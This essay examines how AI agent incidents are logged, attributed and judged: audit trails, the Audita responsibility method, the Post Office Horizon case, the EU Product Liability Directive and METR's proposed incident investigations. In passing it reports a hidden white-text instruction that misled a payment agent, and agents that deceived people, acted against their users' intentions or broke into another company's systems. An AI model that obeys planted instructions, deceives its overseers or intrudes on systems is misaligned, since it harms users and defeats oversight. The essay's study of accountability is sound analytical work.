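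The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with gaps in ordinary liability law, but withdrew it in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that liability for AI therefore still rests mostly on national law, where proving a malfunction and deciding who should pay for it is complex and depends on the case.

### Adding approvals to the log

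The clerk's click is only the last of several permissions behind the payment. Somebody at the wholesaler also chose the agent, connected it to the bank and decided which checks it could do without. Companies often leave such decisions in emails and tickets. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose writing them into the same tamper-evident log as the technical events. They add three kinds of entry:

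- an approval, which authorises something, such as putting a new model version to use
- a waiver, which allows a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose
- an attestation, in which a person states that something is true, such as that testing is complete

Each entry records who made the decision, why, which systems it covers and any conditions. Suppose the wholesaler's log shows that on 20 May the finance director waived the comparison with the supplier file until 30 June to clear a backlog. The clerk still approved the payment, but the director had suspended the check that would probably have stopped it. If the waiver had not been recorded, only the clerk's name would appear in the log.

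Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to demonstrate the idea and worked through two invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-writing assistant. They haven't tested whether real investigators reach better conclusions with such a log. They also say that an auditor can replay the hash chain to confirm that nobody has shortened the log, but a plain chain like the one in their demonstration can't confirm this without an outside checkpoint. That checkpoint would also expose a waiver that the wholesaler inserted later.

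According to the paper, its trails show the order of events but not their causes. For example, the director's waiver came before the payment, but if the supplier file also contained 2208, the comparison would have made no difference.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, try to determine causes as well, and to do so when several agents contributed to the harm. Suppose the wholesaler splits the work among three agents. One reads the invoice, another compares the account with the supplier file and can halt the payment, and the last one pays. Audita would handle the wrong payment like this:

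1. During the run, each agent or person signs every message and lists the earlier messages that prompted it and the effect it is meant to have. The system seals the messages in a Merkle tree.
2. After the loss, the investigator defines the harm precisely, for example as "Halden's money arrived in somebody else's account".
3. Software discards commands that had no part in producing the harm, such as an earlier request that the bank rejected.
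4. It looks for the smallest sets of actions or omissions that would have prevented the harm if they had been different, and reruns the events to confirm each one.
5. It compares each party's conduct with a list of duties that the operator registered beforehand.

The fourth step gives each party a degree of responsibility,

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where X is the set of actions that have to change together and W is the set of other facts that the test has to hold fixed. If a correct reading alone would have saved the payment, the reading agent gets 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The checking agent also gets 1 if a halt alone would have saved it. If two agents had each sent an instruction to pay 2208, and either instruction was enough, both would have to change and each agent would get ½. These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so nobody could use them directly to divide a bill for €4,180.

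Audita calls a party culpable only if it both contributed to the harm and broke one of its duties. An agent that met all its duties but contributed to the harm by misreading an invoice would count as involved but not culpable.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of models that solved school mathematics problems, with some faults inserted deliberately. Audita's responsibility error was 0.159, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.223 for the best competing method and 0.589 for a language model that read the whole log and named a culprit. The competing method did better on the weakest of the three models tested. Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated factory accidents modelled on 42 public accident records, on which Audita's error was zero. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language-model judges always named someone, even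 though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

These scores overstate how well the method works. Du and Chen calculated the correct answers from the same theory of causes and duties that Audita applies, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software follows the theory. Also, a judge allowed to name only one culprit can't match an answer that divides responsibility. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41–51% for three simpler methods.

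The guarantees also assume that the operator can rerun the system exactly, that all influence between the parties passes through the recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. The wholesaler uses a hosted model, so it would get statistical evidence from repeated runs instead of exact proof. If a clerk had quietly edited the supplier file, the recorded messages would not include that influence.

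In one experiment, Du and Chen kept the causes of each incident the same and changed only the list of duties. The verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes that list therefore strongly influences who gets blamed, and in most companies the clerk won't write it.

### Blaming the person who clicked "accept"

Suppose the wholesaler registers the duty "the clerk verifies the account number of every payment". A clerk who missed 2208 would then be culpable under Audita's rules, having both helped cause the loss and breached a duty. This would happen often, judging by the mathematics tests, where the agent with the duty to combine the others' answers correctly shared responsibility for 95–98% of the failures.

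The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest person can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it. On this view, linking approvals to logs could make matters worse, because every click would be recorded under someone's name.

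The objection is serious. The clerk couldn't have seen an instruction hidden in white text. Dissanayake and colleagues also found, in their experiment with coding agents, that people miss a lot even when they do look.

A fuller record of the approval would answer part of this question. The log could include the exact text on the clerk's screen, whether the correct account number appeared beside the requested one, and how many payments the clerk had already approved that hour. In the Halden run, 36 seconds passed between the ledger entry and the approval. At that pace, 200 approvals would take two hours of uninterrupted clicking, which would help the clerk's case. But timing every click is also a way to monitor employees, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs shouldn't legitimise surveillance of workers. The log probably won't show whether the clerk felt free to refuse. It seems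 safest to treat an approval as evidence of permission only, unless other entries establish that the person had the information and time to judge.

### The Post Office Horizon case

British courts convicted hundreds of people on evidence from faulty accounting software long before anyone used AI agents. The Post Office introduced the software, Horizon, in 1999 for the subpostmasters who run its local branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

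The shortfalls were easy to see, but their cause went unrecognised because subpostmasters had no way to see the faults in the software. The Post Office knew of bugs that a person at the counter wouldn't notice, but didn't disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

A change in the law had made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been working properly before a court could admit a statement it produced. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the Post Office supported the change. Since the repeal, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Paul Marshall, whose criticism the journal reports, says the change rested on a belief that most computer errors are visible to the operator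 or come from the operator's input, but that belief fails for unnoticed corruption.

Mason argues in *Evidence from computers* that the repeal in practice reversed the burden of proof, since defendants had to show why a court shouldn't rely on the computer. He begins with a man whose bank statement placed his fish supper in Devon, 450 miles from the Scottish café where he had bought it. If the wholesaler's clerk were charged with fraud in England, the clerk would likewise have to show why the court shouldn't rely on the log entry "accept, user". The clerk would need evidence that the harness sometimes records approvals wrongly, and the wholesaler or the harness maker would hold that evidence.

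In 2019, twenty years after Horizon's introduction, a group of subpostmasters established in court that it was unreliable. Courts overturned some convictions on appeal, and an Act of Parliament in 2024 quashed most of the rest. Disputes over Capture, an older Post Office accounting program, continue. Flinders reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* in June 2026 that the Post Office was opposing appeals by people convicted while using Capture. The Post Office says some of the evidence against them had nothing to do with the program. An official advisory board says the Post Office shouldn't object at all.

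The presumption also still seems to be in place. The government opened a 12-week call for evidence on it in January 2025, but the Solicitors Journal still described it as current law that autumn, and it doesn't appear to have been replaced since. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the government warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device works could slow cases down. It also blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new rule wouldn't prevent.

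The point about delay is fair, because few trials need proof that a phone stores text messages correctly. The argument about disclosure is less convincing. Under the old rule, the Post Office would have had to show that Horizon was working, which is hard to do honestly while keeping a list of known bugs secret. The Ministry of Justice suggests treating messages and posts differently from software-generated evidence. A court could keep the presumption for text messages and require anyone who relies on an agent's log to disclose the known faults of the harness that wrote it.

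### When a court presumes that software is defective

New rules in European civil law can produce nearly the opposite presumption. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product and covers products that go on sale or into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

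The directive won't help Halden. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. But suppose the wholesaler's clerk has an agent at home that sorts family photographs, and it overwrites thousands of them with damaged copies. The clerk could sue its maker:

1. The clerk presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
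2. On request, the court orders the maker to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the maker doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The maker can still try to prove otherwise.
4. Once the clerk has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage, if damage of that kind is typical of the defect.

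If the case remains too difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the clerk shows they are likely. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the maker's liability. The maker can argue for a reduction if the clerk was at fault, for instance by granting the agent unlimited access despite a clear warning, so the clerk may still bear part of the loss.

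The clerk has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation usually ends after ten years. Someone who first opens the photographs two years later can therefore still sue, but the maker may have deleted the log long before then.

### Does this reward good records or sparse ones?

| What the maker does | Likely effect in court |
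|---|---|
| Keeps a full log and discloses it | The log may prove the defect or clear the maker |
| Keeps a full log and withholds it | The court presumes a defect |
| Keeps only metadata and discloses it | No presumption for withholding, but the maker has little to defend itself with |

The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a maker that never recorded which files its agent changed has no such record to disclose. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), on Germany's version of the law, notes that a defendant may have to create documents by compiling existing information. Those documents can't include a prompt that the software didn't store.

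Sparse records can also hurt the maker. The clerk can argue that the poor log makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and if the court then presumes a defect, the maker has no record to rebut it with. The argument works only if the clerk can first show that a defect is likely, which is easier after a crash than when photographs have somehow changed.

So the directive clearly penalises makers that hide a good log, but it is much less reliable at penalising those that fail to keep one. A full log gives a maker inexpensive protection against claims if its agent rarely damages files, but a maker that suspects its agent damages many files has a reason to record less, unless another law requires the log.

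### Have the member states adopted it?

Each country has to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished and listed Lithuania as under way. But Germany had published its act on 27 October, so at least three had finished. Ireland's government says it will meet the deadline, but it hadn't published a draft law as of 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

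The national versions also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold of difficulty for the presumptions, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows it. German courts will be able to order third parties, including software suppliers, to disclose evidence. If a third party refuses, the court can penalise it but can't presume that the defendant's product was defective. In the photograph case, a court could use this power to obtain the model developer's copy of the agent's requests.

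Britain is further behind. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products, and expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### Which forum should examine the record?

A log gets its practical value from someone who can demand it and act on it.

| Forum | Which records it can get | What it can decide | Main weakness |
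|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | whatever the company holds | repairs and discipline | the company judges itself |
| Outside auditor | what the contract allows | whether the company's claims hold | the client pays and can limit the scope |
| Regulator | what its legal powers cover | orders and fines | many harms fall outside its laws |
| Court | what it orders the parties to disclose | liability and compensation | somebody has to notice the harm and sue |
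| Standing investigator | what the law compels companies to provide | causes and recommendations | no country seems to have one for AI agents |

Air accident boards are the usual model for a standing investigator. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence about a crash and determines its probable cause. It doesn't decide who is liable, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so pilots and engineers have less to lose by being open with investigators.

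On 28 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed outside investigations of serious AI incidents. The proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, would have companies log all incidents in which agents acted against their users' or developers' intentions. Independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. In May, METR had documented 44 such incidents at four companies.

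Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people and whether they might have done something worse. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. They would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with shorter ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

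This goes well beyond the access that OpenAI gave its outside investigators. The obvious way to get more is to compel companies by law, but there are good arguments against that:

- An outside body with access to several developers' unreleased models would be an attractive target for thieves. METR itself disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.
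- Training data and source code are valuable trade secrets, and a broad power to demand them could turn into a search for anything incriminating.
- Employees may say less to an investigator who can compel them, and companies may record less if every candid entry could end up in an investigator's hands.

METR also isn't neutral, since it would be an obvious choice to carry out such investigations and has raised money partly to do so.

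Lawmakers could deal with much of this. Investigators could work on the developer's premises, as Ezell and colleagues suggest. Germany's new act lets a court appoint an expert to assess whether secret material needs protection, and during that procedure the other parties can see it only through their lawyers. A rule like the one for air accident reports would protect employees who speak openly. The incentive to record less is harder to remove, and a power to demand logs is of little use unless companies must also keep them. Compulsory access would be excessive for a lost €4,180, when a court can rely on a bank statement. It is much easier to justify when hundreds of agents have broken into another company and the only complete transcripts belong to the company that ran them.
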